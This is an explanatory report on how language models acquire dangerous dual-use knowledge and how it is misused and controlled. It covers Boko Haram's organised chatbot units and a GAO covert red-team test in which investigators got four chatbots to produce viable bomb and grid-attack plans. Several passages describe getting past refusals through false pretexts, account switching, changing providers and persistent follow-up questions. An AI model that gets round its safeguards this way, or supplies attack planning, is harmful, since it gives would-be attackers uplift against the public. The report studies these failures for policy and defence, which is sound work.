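# Dangerous knowledge in AI systems: how models acquire it, how people misuse it and how it is controlled

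## What dangerous knowledge is and how a model comes by it

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model picks up facts from this text instead of having them programmed in by hand, and a great deal of what people have written describes how they hurt one another. Newspapers report attacks, courts describe in their judgments how defendants committed their crimes, and forensic manuals explain what traces a killing leaves. Doctors publish case reports on injured and poisoned patients, and extremists post their manifestos online. A model trained on unfiltered text will learn from some of this material, and people worry that it will then give the useful parts to someone who wants to cause similar harm.

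Developers train models on this kind of text for ordinary reasons. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes building a compact model for sorting text. The developers wanted factual prose and long documents, so the training material included news articles, papers from the open medical archive PubMed Central and a legal collection containing court opinions. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) reports further training on 8.3 million US court opinions, about 13 billion words.

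Training data also contains extremist writing. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, examined Dolma, an open training collection of about 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They drew 200,000 documents at random, had language models pick out those that met a definition of extremism, and had another model recheck the results. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read thirty of the remaining texts. Ten were extremist, six were hate speech without an extremist story behind it, and four were news articles about extremism. They estimate that about one document in 2,000 is harmful. Dolma has some 5 billion documents, so even if the estimate were ten times too high, hundreds of thousands would be harmful. Only two of the thirty texts openly called for violence, however, and calling for violence doesn't teach anyone how to commit it. The estimate measures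 how much extremist writing the training data contains, not how much technique a model learns from it.

Web pages that discuss hate or violence are far more common than pages that promote it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorted 3 million web pages into those that promote harm, those that only discuss it and those that do neither. In FineWeb, a widely used training collection, 0.3% of pages promoted hate or violence and 3.5% discussed them. In the raw web archive Common Crawl, the shares were 0.2% and 1.2%. FineWeb has more news in it, partly because quality filters remove shopping pages. The paper's sorting program did worst on hate and violence, catching 44% of the pages that promoted them, compared with 88% of the harmful sexual pages. Most of its false alarms were pages that only reported an incident, so the dangerous material can't be found just by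 looking in an obviously bad part of the web.

### Knowledge with two uses

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with civilian and military uses. Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a deadly pathogen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used a broader term, "information hazard", for the risk of harm from spreading true information.

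Suppose a hospital publishes a report on a patient poisoned by a relative. The report describes an illness that at first looked like something common, the sign that made one doctor doubt the diagnosis, and the laboratory test that confirmed the poisoning. A doctor can use the report to catch the next case sooner, a detective to work out when the poisoning began and what to ask the laboratory for, and a poisoner to learn what the hospital overlooked. The danger doesn't lie in any single sentence, and removing the report would also take it away from the doctor and the detective.

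### Four routes into a model

Models acquire most dangerous knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict a very large body of text. For weeks or months, the model guesses the next token in a passage, compares its guess with the actual token, and slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A model that predicts toxicology papers well has in effect learned a good deal of toxicology, although its weights don't store any paper as a file that someone could find and delete. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". Even a small amount of text can be enough for a model to learn from. They note that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French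 phrases in English pages.

The developer controls this route and must act before training starts, when its staff collect and clean the text. Few others have this control, because few can afford to develop a leading system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from over a hundred experts, put the cost of doing so from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Not every public document ends up in the training text. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) searched the training text of the open model OLMo 2 for the titles and sample sentences of 36 documents, including medical case reports and US appeal court opinions, and found none of them.

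Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiological images, and someone else could use the same procedure with texts on explosives. Fine-tuning can add knowledge or restore knowledge that the developer had tried to suppress. Developers decide whether to offer fine-tuning through their own services, and some do, but anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model without permission. Fine-tuning can also pass knowledge from one model to another. In distillation, a weaker model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples.

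In retrieval, software fetches text from the web or a database and gives it to the model while it answers, without changing the model's weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a model can summarise a document and explain the hard parts even when its developer has kept the whole topic out of the training text. Control over what the model can read then lies with whoever connects it to a search engine, whoever keeps the page online and, partly, the user, who can paste in a document. The model receives this material at the moment of use, perhaps years after the developer chose the training text.

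Finally, a model can work out dangerous knowledge for itself. It may combine facts from its training to infer something that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model that learned only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones and could then identify the city as Paris, though the paper calls the ability unreliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a related ability in OpenAI's GPT-4o but no sign of it in the smaller GPT-4o mini. A model may also learn by experiment. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents, systems that plan and use tools with little supervision, designing a protein, testing it and then redesigning it. They also mention a biological model that generated a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Knowledge that a model works out for itself is the hardest kind to control because there is no document to remove.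 Developers can still remove some of the background knowledge before training. After that, control depends on the people who decide which tools and laboratory equipment the model may operate.

### Knowing, explaining and doing

People who discuss the danger often treat three questions as one: whether a model knows a technique, whether it will explain it, and whether anyone can carry it out. Here, a model "knows" something only in the sense that it can produce correct text about it when nothing prevents it from doing so.

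The usual obstacle to extracting dangerous knowledge from a model is refusal, its trained habit of declining a request. Developers instil this habit after pretraining, largely by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Many also screen the model's inputs and outputs with a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic points out that these safeguards control the output but don't remove the stored knowledge. Users can therefore still reach it with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, and others split it into innocent-looking parts. Bengio and colleagues cite one public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks of this general kind on leading models.

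Testers can learn very little about a model's knowledge from its refusals. A model that declines every question about nerve agents may still have extensive knowledge of chemistry. Testers can just as easily overestimate the knowledge of a model that answers everything, since many of its answers may be made up.

Carrying out a laboratory technique takes more than an explanation of it. The work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally acquire only at the bench, and on equipment and materials that a text answer cannot supply. Models can partly make up for missing skill, because they can examine a photograph or video of a failed procedure and suggest what went wrong. In computing, the step from explanation to action is smaller, because the explanation of an attack may itself be a working program that an agent with access to a computer can run.

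This report is about misuse, which differs from misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intent, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. The two need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since some humans have terrible goals, but they think this is avoidable in principle. Developers use refusal training to try to avoid it, teaching the model to follow its user's wishes only up to a point they choose.

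### "It is already on the internet"

Whether a model's dangerous knowledge matters in practice depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Even a model with extensive knowledge of weapons gives no uplift if the person would have got just as far without it.

Sceptics argue that the information is already on the internet. Models learned it in pretraining from texts that are mostly public, and a determined person can find them. The obstacles that stop most would-be attackers are getting equipment and regulated materials and performing difficult procedures. If so, a chatbot only makes the information faster to find, and restricting its answers hinders students and doctors more than attackers. The first uplift studies on biological weapons gave this view some support. They found small effects or none, and most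 of the effects they found were too weak to distinguish from chance.

The hard part is finding, combining and correcting the relevant facts, which are scattered across specialist papers and unreliable forum posts that a beginner cannot tell apart. A model can gather these facts, explain them plainly and adapt them to one person's circumstances. It can also diagnose the step that failed, which a library cannot do. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In a more recent uplift study they cite, models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on harmless tasks that stood in for steps towards a biological weapon. They add that earlier studies had small and possibly unrepresentative groups of participants and quickly became outdated as models improved.

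Both sides can agree about what is online and still disagree about what the attacker lacks. Someone who is missing one fact gains little from a model, because a search will find it. Someone who has the facts but cannot tell why the procedure keeps failing may gain a lot. Someone without the materials gains nothing unless the model also helps to get them. The sceptical argument is therefore strong for a technique that one page explains completely, but much weaker for a project of many steps, any of which can go wrong. Even for such projects, it is unsettled whether models mainly turn beginners into capable attackers or mainly save time for people who already have the training.

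The comparison also changes as models become more widely available. If a freely available model already answers a question, the next model to answer it adds almost nothing, and its developer can truthfully say so. Bengio and colleagues warn that many such small additions can still add up to a large increase in risk.

### What changes when people can use the model

A model endangers hardly anyone before it is deployed. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users, and the number of people who use AI has since passed a billion. If one in a million of those 700 million wanted help with an attack, that would be 700 people. Deployment also gives models tools. A model with a search engine can find information it didn't learn in pretraining, and one that can run programs or operate laboratory software can do part of the work itself.

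Anyone can download the weights, or learned numbers, of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it once it is released. Such models let poorer institutions and independent researchers study and adapt technology they could never afford to build, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They also let anyone fine-tune away the refusals in private. The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones offers less protection than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that the gap between the best models of each kind narrowed during 2025, to an estimated lag of less than a year.

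Dangerous knowledge can be controlled at many points. Before training, a developer can use data filtering to remove chosen documents or words from the training text. After training, it can teach the model to refuse, or try unlearning, which changes the model so that it no longer shows knowledge it has learned. Shah and colleagues described unlearning in 2025 as ideal but technically still elusive. The developer then decides whether to release the weights, and if it keeps them it has to protect them from theft. While people use the model, classifiers can screen requests and answers, and staff can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Vetted access limits restricted abilities to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Whoever supplies the tools can limit what the model may search or operate. Most of these controls are lost with an open-weight model. Those built into the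 weights before release remain, but a determined user can try to undo them. Some controls do not depend on the model, such as a synthetic DNA company screening its orders.

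## How Boko Haram used chatbots

One of the most detailed accounts of people using chatbots for violence concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the state in northeastern Nigeria since 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, published a study of the movement's use of AI with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy. Its title, "God has helped us, and so will AI", quotes a former commander.

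HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They came from two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Between them, they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Earlier research on jihadists and AI dealt mostly with propaganda, which outsiders can see online. Few people can get fighters to talk about other uses. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she had worked on the movement for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before the interviews.

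Journalists disagree about when she did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The later dates are more likely. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* (July 2026) also places the interviews in the past year, and the earlier dates match the period the members described. Most of the use they described took place in 2023 and 2024, though one member could speak about 2025, according to an AFP report, eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The chatbots they described were therefore one to three years old when the study came out.

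### What the members asked for

The members said they used chatbots before, during and after attacks. Beforehand they asked what captured military hardware was, why a weapon had stopped working and how to improve an explosive device. During an operation they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they used the chatbots to review what had gone wrong. They also asked about drones, vehicle repairs and supplies. One member told Juelich that the group would ask the AI whenever they didn't clearly understand something.

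About ten of the 27 talked about explosives, according to Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based on Al Jazeera's reporting. A former JAS commander said that a chatbot's advice on chemicals had made the group's bombs more powerful. *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), Dominican Republic Post's reprint of the Al Jazeera report, describes how bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot when they got stuck. Skai.gr notes that most of the information already existed in manuals or online. But chatbots gave the fighters answers that fitted the materials they had, and the fighters could ask again when something didn't work.

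The sceptical argument about public information is weakest for this kind of help. But Boko Haram bombed the United Nations building in Abuja in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, and it had its own bomb-makers throughout. If the commander remembers correctly, the chatbot improved the group's existing bomb-making.

Captured weapons come without the training that soldiers get. ASIS reports that fighters used AI to learn how to operate and maintain specialised firearms they had stolen. A patient person who knew a weapon's name could find much of this information in manuals, but a chatbot can also help identify the weapon.

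The advice on tactics is the hardest to attribute to AI. A former fighter said that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and that it had learned from AI that 20 are sometimes enough. Armies have long written about the merits of small, well-coordinated units. allAfrica's *Boko Haram Is Back, and Nigeria's IDP Return Policy Is in Trouble* lists night assaults on foot, drones and feints among ISWAP's methods without mentioning AI. The chatbot may have suggested the change, or it may have given commanders an argument for something they were already learning from their losses.

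### Trainers and AI units

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use chatbots, and that one session drew some 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes dozens of members huddled around a big screen while the visitors coached them. The trainers brought laptops with encryption software already installed. They set up accounts, explained how to word requests and get past refusals, and stayed available for questions afterwards. JAS members said they had received training through other jihadist contacts.

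Juelich concludes that armed groups now share AI skills through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills and drone knowledge. She thinks the Islamic State has probably trained its other affiliates in the same way. She interviewed only people from Boko Haram, so she is inferring this from how the network usually works.

Both factions then set up AI units behind the front line. Former commanders described teams of five to 20 people, and one JAS commander spoke of 23 working in a solar-powered room. The staff included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves. They passed their questions to a commander or to the unit, which asked the chatbot and sent back the answer. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders limited access to trusted and trained operators so that they could oversee it.

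This makes it harder for a developer to find dangerous users. A handful of paid accounts may serve hundreds of fighters, and the people typing are practised at wording requests. They also know enough about weapons to notice some of the wrong answers, which a lone beginner can't do. If the developer closes an account, the unit loses that subscription and opens another account.

The chatbots refused some requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but the members called these refusals manageable. Trained users gave a false reason for asking, turned to their trainers for help, switched accounts or took the question to another company's model. With six chatbots to choose from, the group needed only one to answer. Daniel Byman, a terrorism expert at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" systems in this way.

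### The motorcycles and the trench

The fighters did not need to disguise some of their requests. ISWAP fighters attack military bases on motorcycles, and a defensive trench once stopped them. One commander had seen a film in which a motorcycle jumps over a bridge. According to the blogger dexteringram's *The handler was the app*, which retells the story from Juelich's study, the commander told a chatbot which motorcycles his men were riding and how far they needed to jump, and it gave him instructions. Mechanics tuned the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight mastered the jump, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), which cites the study. A former member told Juelich, "The next time we attacked, we could jump."

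The group got the idea from the film, and it already had the motorcycles, the mechanics and men who were prepared to die practising. The chatbot explained how to prepare the motorcycles and ride the jump. Stunt riders and motocross coaches teach this openly, and working out how far a moving object flies before it lands is school physics. The group could have found most of this with a search engine, though someone would have had to adapt it to those motorcycles and that trench.

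The group had the AI's advice at the trench but still needed trial and error. More than two riders died for every one who learned the jump, which gives some idea of how much the instructions left to practice. Another former fighter nonetheless told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," as quoted in the Washington Examiner.

No filter for weapons content would have caught the request. To filter the knowledge out of the training data, a developer would have to remove motorsport, vehicle mechanics and much of elementary physics. Refusal training is also a poor fit, because nearly everyone who asks how to jump a motorcycle over a gap has a harmless reason, such as a hobby or a film stunt. A classifier that reads the conversation would find only a motorcycle and a distance. It might have flagged a mention of the army base, but the commander could get his answer without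 mentioning it.

The request was dangerous because of who was asking and why. A developer can sometimes infer both from an account's history, which might include a question about explosives as well as one about jumping ditches. But the factions used several accounts with several companies, so the same developer may never have received both questions. Vetted access wouldn't help much either, unless companies required proof of identity even for questions about motorcycles.

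AI companies have used the episode in their defence, pointing out that such information is dual-use and that learning to jump a motorcycle is not harmful in itself. Juelich largely agrees. She told AFP that such requests aren't necessarily nefarious, but that "explosives don't fall into that category" and that the safeguards should have worked there. Yet much of the help the members described, with repairs, supplies, how many men to send and what went wrong last time, was more like the motorcycle advice, so a developer could fix every failure on explosives and still leave most of that help available.

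It is also uncertain which attack this was and how it ended. The editor of the AI Incident Database provisionally dates it to 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian newspaper reported that fighters on motorcycles crossed the trenches in an assault on the town of Kukawa that day. The newspaper didn't mention AI, and it reported that the state governor had praised the army for decisively defeating the attackers. But dexteringram writes that the fighters took the base. If this was the Kukawa attack, the fighters jumped the trench but achieved little else.

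### How far to trust the testimony

Juelich's evidence comes from former members' memories, often recorded a year or more after the event. Defectors may want to seem important, or may credit the AI with something a bomb-maker had learned from his own failures. Because the factions restricted access, some defectors probably heard the chatbot's answers only secondhand; the man who said the group would always ask the AI spoke of "they", not "I". Without the chat logs, nobody can check what a chatbot answered or which version the group used. As Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026) points out, the testimony doesn't establish that every answer was accurate or that every attempt to use one succeeded.

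There are also reasons to believe the broad picture. Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, so she could return to doubtful points. Members of two enemy factions described similar training, units and rules of access. People also misremember the wording of a chatbot's answer much more easily than they invent a room full of colleagues working on laptops, so the testimony is stronger evidence of how the factions organised their use of AI than of how much the AI helped them.

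Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. One passage of the study, quoted by ASIS, describes how improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have allowed. Although this sounds stronger, it compares several improvements with one, so it doesn't measure how much AI helped.

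Besides using a search engine, ISWAP could also call on the Islamic State, which had sent someone to teach members to use chatbots and could presumably send someone to teach bomb-making. A chatbot, however, would still be available at any hour after a visiting expert had left. Its benefit would then lie mostly in speed and convenience, which a group that fights every week may value highly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and the members' accounts fit that description well.

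Chatbots from 2023 and 2024 knew less and made more mistakes than current ones, so a unit with the same training could get better advice today. But developers have since strengthened their safeguards, and Juelich didn't test whether the members' methods still work. Some members said they were open to weapons that cause mass casualties, but the chatbot uses they described were all conventional.

### What the companies answered

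Google spokesman Karl Ryan disputed the study, telling The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed it and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". That may be true of the responses they saw, but it doesn't show what a bomb-maker read on his laptop in 2024. He could also have asked follow-up questions until the answer was specific enough, or tried another company's chatbot.

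OpenAI and Anthropic replied in more general terms. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it forbids terrorist use, that its systems are designed to refuse requests about building weapons, and that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. That practice also came into question after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Anthropic said that its safeguards are built to refuse requests about explosives and attack planning, and that no single company can counter these threats alone. Neither company said in its reply how often its safeguards failed in the period the members described.

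The companies generally say that their newer models have stronger protections. ASIS calls this debatable and cites a review by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which found that the companies' safety commitments had mostly weakened since 2025. But a company can weaken its commitments while its classifiers improve, so tests are better evidence. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models prompts from real terrorism cases, and the models fully refused only 57% of the time.

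Juelich responds to the companies that one provider's strong safeguards do little good while others don't care, since "we are only as strong as the weakest one". This argument is persuasive for an organised group with accounts across providers, but less so for someone who gives up after one chatbot refuses.

The information that would settle much of this is scattered. Companies may have records of suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers have interviews. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine these. Such a centre might have connected the motorcycle question with the explosives question, if both companies had kept the records and seen a reason to share them.

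### Attackers without an organisation

Most people who plan an attack in Europe or North America have no foreign trainers and no bomb-maker nearby. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected plots in which such people used generative AI. In ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova write that the institute has identified "at least eleven" since the start of 2025, but they analyse twelve. They open with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he used AI in the potential planning but have released few details.

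Eleven or twelve plots in almost two years is a small number for two continents. The collection surely misses some would-be attackers who used a chatbot, because it includes only cases in which someone discovered the use and made it public. Some of the plots it does include may not have depended on a chatbot. Small Wars Journal also cites the analysts Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. Some increase was to be expected as the general public took up the same tools, since plotters also began using search engines and smartphones when everybody else did.

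Renard and colleagues also go further than Juelich does, writing that her work shows how easily terrorist groups can get past all the chatbots' guardrails. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards", and her interviewees remembered being refused.

Reports also differ in what they count as using AI. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a survey by MEMRI, an institute that monitors jihadist media. One of its main examples is the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, because he used Meta's "AI-enabled" smart glasses in preparing and carrying out the attack. Such glasses contain a camera, and using them to film a street differs from getting advice from a chatbot.

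In the other well-known case, on the same day, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's special forces, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police later said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and whether a product he wanted was legal in a neighbouring state. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

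Livelsberger already had the money, the vehicle, legal access to what he bought and years of military experience. The chatbot saved him some searching. A federal explosives official said the device was less sophisticated than investigators would have expected from a man with his background, so the chatbot's advice doesn't seem to have added much to his skill. Investigators could say this with some confidence because they had his questions and the remains of the device, whereas Juelich had neither for the bombs that JAS says it improved.

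## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried to get plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the office how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or harm the economy. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released on 18 November 2026, that all four chatbots produced workable plans.

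### How the investigators ran it

GAO chose the four chatbots that Americans used most in April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled them A to D so that readers can't tell which company's product gave which plan. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each chatbot only once.

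The investigators posed as ordinary users, Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. Markus Brinsa, an entrepreneur who writes about chatbot failures, describes the method in more detail in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities and started on the free versions, then paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. They ended each test as soon as the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

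The investigators needed less than 12 hours with each chatbot, which is fast even if these were working hours and a test stretched over two days. GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The invented users knew little about AI, but the people typing were professional investigators. They knew that chatbots can be persuaded to answer, had days of paid time to try, and had no reason to fear arrest. A frightened teenager might have stopped at the first refusal. But the investigators stopped at the first plan that looked feasible, while a real attacker could have kept improving it for months.

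Two chatbots proposed a vehicle bomb and gave a specific building, date and time. The other two named specific electrical substations, and one suggested a drone and the other firearms. Only one of these two gave any timing, a season of the year.

### What the experts checked

Because a plausible plan can still fail in practice, the investigators asked experts about the chatbots' plans. ABC News reports that they consulted a bomb squad commander from the fire department of a large metropolitan area. According to Brinsa, they asked a director at an association of electric companies about the grid. They also found and photographed some of the suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited some of the places. They built nothing, and GAO acknowledged that it couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

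Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). The site visits turned up mistakes, including roads in the wrong place in one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). These are the easiest mistakes for an attacker to correct, since anyone who visits the site will notice them and can ask the chatbot for a new version, while an error in the chemistry would be much harder for a beginner to find.

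GAO called information viable if a person would probably be able to carry out plans made with it. An attack based on a viable plan can still fail because of traffic, bad weather or a passing police car. The definition also specifies little about the attacker's skill. The bomb squad commander could judge whether the instructions were right, but he didn't watch a beginner try to follow them. Controlled trials of uplift test this more directly by having beginners attempt a task with and without a chatbot.

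### Joining public information into a plan

GAO writes that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots combined it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO thus accepts the sceptics' premise that the information is already on the internet, but not that this alone shows chatbots add no risk.

The choices in planning an attack depend on one another. The method limits the choice of place, the place affects the date and the transport, and all of them affect what the attacker has to buy and how early. A chatbot can gather the scattered facts and also fit these choices together in one conversation, adjusting the rest of the plan if the user changes one part.

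US secrecy rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An attack plan from a chatbot is slightly different, because a patient person could have done most of the chatbot's work without it. The question is therefore whether saving people that work makes attacks more likely.

There are reasons to think it does. People who intend violence often lose their nerve while they prepare, or a relative notices something, or they confide in an informant. Each additional week of preparation allows more time for this to happen. A long and confusing planning stage probably also discourages some people from starting.

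But after planning, the attacker still has to get the materials, build the device and travel, and these are the stages that shopkeepers and neighbours can notice. Suppose an attack takes three months to prepare, including three weeks of planning. A chatbot that cuts the planning to one day shortens the preparation by less than a quarter. Many attackers also use a car, a knife or a gun that they already own, which takes hardly any planning. Chatbots most help people who have an ambitious project but little ability to organise it, and nobody knows how many such people there are. Even with a chatbot's help, a project can fail. ABC News notes that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model.

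A long plan also gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake than a single answer does. If a plan has twenty steps and the chatbot has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty are right is about 36%. A user who can spot and fix errors, as Boko Haram's weapons specialists sometimes could, will do better than this. A beginner working alone from a long plan is less likely to succeed than the word "viable" suggests, unless a visit would reveal the errors.

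The weakest part of GAO's claim is the comparison with "weeks or months". The investigators measured the hours they spent with the chatbots, but no second team planned the same attacks with only a search engine. Such a team might have needed a month, but professional investigators with a clear assignment might also have finished in a week, in which case the chatbot would have saved days. GAO could have found out at modest cost by giving a few colleagues the same scenarios and no chatbot, and asking the same experts to judge both sets of plans without knowing which was which. Until someone does this, the test supports the claim that chatbots can do the joining, but doesn't show how much faster they are than a competent person with a search engine.

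Even so, the finding means that sceptics have to do more than show that each fact in a chatbot's answer has a public source. They also have to argue that would-be attackers can put the facts together by themselves, or that putting them together was never what held them back.

### Safeguards that worked and then didn't

Depending on the platform, the chatbot declined requests or removed information, or the company suspended the account. GAO got around these safeguards on all four chatbots with what it calls common techniques, which it didn't publish. The investigators started with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. According to Brinsa, these prompts failed on all four chatbots, and the investigators succeeded only after they continued with their own questions.

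One company suspended the covert account only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault. By then the investigators had their plans. If a plan takes hours to obtain and weeks to carry out, a company that notices a day late could still prevent the attack by calling the police. Closing the account alone would leave the attacker with everything he has already copied.

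GAO didn't publish the number of failed attempts on each platform, and the available figures come from the companies. Walsh said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. About a third of the replies were benign, a third were refusals, and others steered the user towards something less harmful. FedScoop quoted Walsh as saying, "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" OpenAI gave a similar account in its letter to GAO. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy.

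Three in 325 is a failure rate of just under 1%, but the chance of a failure grows when someone keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a person who makes five has about a 5% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and a person who makes 300 has a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from a refusal how to word the next request, and repeated suspicious requests can get an account closed. Still, the arithmetic shows how a company can correctly report that its safeguards nearly always held while GAO correctly reports that they failed.

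The plan may instead have consisted largely of answers that were acceptable one by one, which would be a harder problem to fix. A question about the date of a public event or the capacity of a vehicle breaks no rule, and a reviewer who grades each response separately will pass the answer. OpenAI's count doesn't show whether the three bad answers contained the parts the plan needed. If they did, better refusals would have stopped the plan; otherwise, the company and any output classifier would have to judge the conversation as a whole.

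Walsh concluded more broadly that working out the morals or the cause behind a question "is currently beyond this technology". That is true of a single question, as it would be for a librarian, but it is less convincing for a long conversation. The commander who asked about jumping motorcycles needed to reveal nothing about his purpose, whereas GAO's investigators made requests that all four systems identified as dangerous at some point. The systems went on to help anyway, which looks more like a failure to act on a warning than an inability to work out a user's purpose.

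### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. They described the changes in general terms, saying that they test their systems continually, have updated and expanded their safeguards, and rely on several layers of protection. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release, and OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains", according to Mascaro.

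These improvements may well be real, but GAO hasn't repeated the test on the newer models, so its results don't show whether they are. The objection that the models are out of date will apply to nearly every careful test of this kind. GAO tested in the spring, finished its report in October and released it in November, and the companies had replaced their models by then.

Anthropic answered in more detail. It wrote that "we take the finding seriously" and didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but it said it could not verify GAO's results. According to FedScoop, it also told GAO that it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", and therefore uses several in sequence. The principle is sensible, but the test doesn't support it well, because a user got past whatever layers were in place on each platform.

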